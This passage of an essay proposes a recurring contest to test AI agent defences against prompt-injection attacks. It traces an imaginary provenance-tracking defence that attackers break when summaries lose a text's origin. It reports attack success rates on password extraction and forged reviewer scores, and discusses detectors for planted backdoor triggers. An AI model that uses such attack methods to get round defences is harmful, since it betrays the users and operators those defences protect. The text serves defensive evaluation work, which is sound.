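Organisers would repeat the AI attacks every six months with the best attacking models available. They would keep the budget fixed in dollars, so the same defence would face a stronger attack as computing becomes cheaper.

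### One entry from start to finish

Turnstile is an imaginary entry in the first profile. It tracks where each piece of text came from and blocks an action if its important details came from an untrusted source. Without a defence, the agent completes 160 of 200 ordinary tasks, so an entry must let it complete at least 112.

| Month | Stage | Best attack, out of 200 scenarios | Tasks completed, out of 200 |
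|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | Phase 1 | 31, then 28 in the repeat | 136 |
| 8 | Repair | 2, using the phase 1 attack | 124 |
| 9–11 | Phase 2, as a focus candidate | 8 | 124 |
| 12–14 | Phase 3, on the first two models | 7 | 124 |
| 12–14 | Phase 3, on a third model | 17, then 15 in the repeat | 118 |
| 14 | Listed for the first two models | | |
| 19 | New attack on the first two models | 24, then 21 in the repeat | 124 |

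An AI attacker breaks Turnstile in phase 1 because the program loses the record of a text's origin when the agent summarises it. The designers repair this by treating a summary as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source. The agent completes 12 fewer tasks after the repair, but Turnstile stays above the minimum.

Turnstile then survives phase 2, although attackers spend 900 hours on it. The attackers succeed in 8 of 200 scenarios, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 2% to 8%, so Turnstile's survival does not prove that the rate is below 5%. The list should therefore give the result as well as the verdict.

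In phase 3, organisers add a model that the designers have not seen, and attackers break Turnstile on it. The committee then lists Turnstile only for the other two models.

Five months later, a newly released AI model finds a better attack within the same budget and breaks Turnstile on both. Organisers confirm the result within days and remove Turnstile. Companies that use it can switch to another listed defence or to the strict rules while its designers prepare a new version for the next contest. Like eSTREAM's committee, this one chose a design with a serious flaw, but users learn about it quickly and have an alternative.

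### Models that change within months

Many AI companies replace their models within months, so even a 14-month contest may finish after its models are out of date. But the contest tests defences that can be transferred to a new model, and organisers can rerun the same attack programs on that model in a few days. This takes much less work than repeating eSTREAM's cryptanalysis would have.

The organisers will also have to change the contest as they go. *SoK* (2026), a study of a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that perfecting the design beforehand was unrealistic because AI was changing so fast. Before the final, DARPA held three unscored rounds in which teams and organisers could find problems. An AI version of eSTREAM should hold at least one such round.

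A shorter contest provides weaker evidence because attackers have less time to think of new ideas. F-FCSR-H was public for three years before anyone broke it. AI attackers can partly compensate by searching faster, but they may all miss the same idea, so the list needs expiry dates.

A defence may also work only on the model its designers used. Jain and colleagues found that models have very different weaknesses. When the model had to protect a password, attacks succeeded in 30 of 60 cases against Claude Opus 4.6 but only 3 of 60 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that forged a reviewer's score to get a paper accepted succeeded in none of 60 cases against Claude and 26 of 60 against Gemini.

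Attacks also often fail to transfer between models. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% of trials succeeded against the original model and 12% against other models. A defence could therefore look strong on a new model only because attackers had prepared for an old one, so attackers need time to adapt to each model.

AI Singapore required the same defence to work on three models, which is a good way to find general methods. But a company needs a defence only for the model it uses, and requiring success on every model would have eliminated Turnstile. It is better to test on several models and list those on which each defence survived. The choice of defence still matters a great deal on a single model. In the contest run by Jain and colleagues, attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defences.

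### Cheap defences and familiar attacks

Contests can reward entrants for preparing for the test. In their own contest's warm-up, Brown and colleagues wrote a few lines of code that added random noise to each picture and hid how confident the classifier was. The code completely stopped two of the three fixed attacks but did not solve the underlying problem.

An AI version of eSTREAM would be better protected against entrants tailoring their defences to the test, because attackers could read each defence and design new attacks for it. Organisers would also keep the test scenarios secret until the attack programs run. Entrants could still prepare for the general type of task, so at least some scenarios should come from companies' real use of agents, with private information removed.

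Competition to use the least computation is easier to prevent. Bernstein discusses a commander choosing a runner to carry news from Marathon to Athens. A commander who knows how soon the message must arrive has less reason to insist on the fastest runner. Likewise, organisers who know how much computation companies can spare for a defence should set that as a limit and ignore differences below it. Designers who meet the limit then gain nothing by weakening a defence to save a little more computation. eSTREAM, by contrast, rejected Dragon partly because other secure ciphers were faster.

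### Too many entries

AI can both write and attack defences, so organisers could receive far more entries than they can handle. They could screen entries with a short automatic attack. At $300 each, screening 1,500 entries would cost $450,000. Entrants could pay the $300 as a deposit and get it back if their defence survives, so organisers would pay only for the survivors. Brown and colleagues similarly suggested that any team could put up the prize for breaking its own defence and recover the money if nobody succeeded. Organisers should waive the deposit for students and others who can't afford it.

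With enough weak entries, some will survive by chance. Suppose 1,000 entries have a flaw that lets the best attack succeed in 8% of scenarios. Each would have about a 7% chance of going unbroken in a given phase, so roughly 70 would survive phase 1. If each phase used fresh scenarios and chance results were independent, fewer than one on average would survive all three. But repeated phases won't expose a flaw if nobody thinks of the attack that exploits it, and hundreds of near-copies may share one such flaw. The committee should group similar entries and test one from each group.

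Attackers may also flood the organisers with false claims. The automatic repeat test removes most of these before anyone has to read them. In the second profile, each attack requires retraining a model, so attackers should pay for the repeat test if their claim fails.

### Judges who compete

Six of the ten people who made eSTREAM's final selection had designed ciphers in the contest. ARIA faces a milder conflict of interest. It will choose the arena's challenges, and its *Scaling Trust Programme Thesis* (2026) says ARIA also plans to enter an agent and an attacking team as baselines. Baselines are useful, but they should not be eligible for prizes. The same document proposes that a board drawn from universities, industry and civil society decide on rule changes.

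An AI contest should go further than eSTREAM and bar entrants from its committee, though they can still earn money as attackers. Such a ban would have been damaging in eSTREAM's small field, but an AI contest would need fewer specialists on its committee because the rules settle most breaks automatically. The committee would mainly decide which entries become focus candidates and which survivors to list.

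An AI company would have a conflict of interest if it entered a defence, supplied the model it protects and also supplied one of the AI attackers. If that attacker performed badly, outsiders could not tell whether the defence was good or the attacker had not tried. Jain and colleagues note that attacking models sometimes refuse to help. Organisers should therefore use attackers from at least three developers and publish their results separately.

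### Defences that should not enter

The contest should exclude any defence for which organisers can't write a reliable winning condition. This would rule out a filter against all harmful answers, for example, because even experts may disagree about which answers it should block. For weapons filters, a fixed minimum test is more realistic than a contest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which tests whether a model resists types of attack that other developers' models already withstand. The standard does not certify that a model is secure.

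The competition should also exclude detectors for deception or hidden goals that nobody planted. Organisers would not know which models were deceptive, so when a detector found nothing, they could not tell whether it was correct or had missed a case. They could run a separate contest with planted triggers, but should recommend the winning methods only for finding such triggers.

Measures against bad advice to honest users don't belong in the contest either, because there is no attacker.
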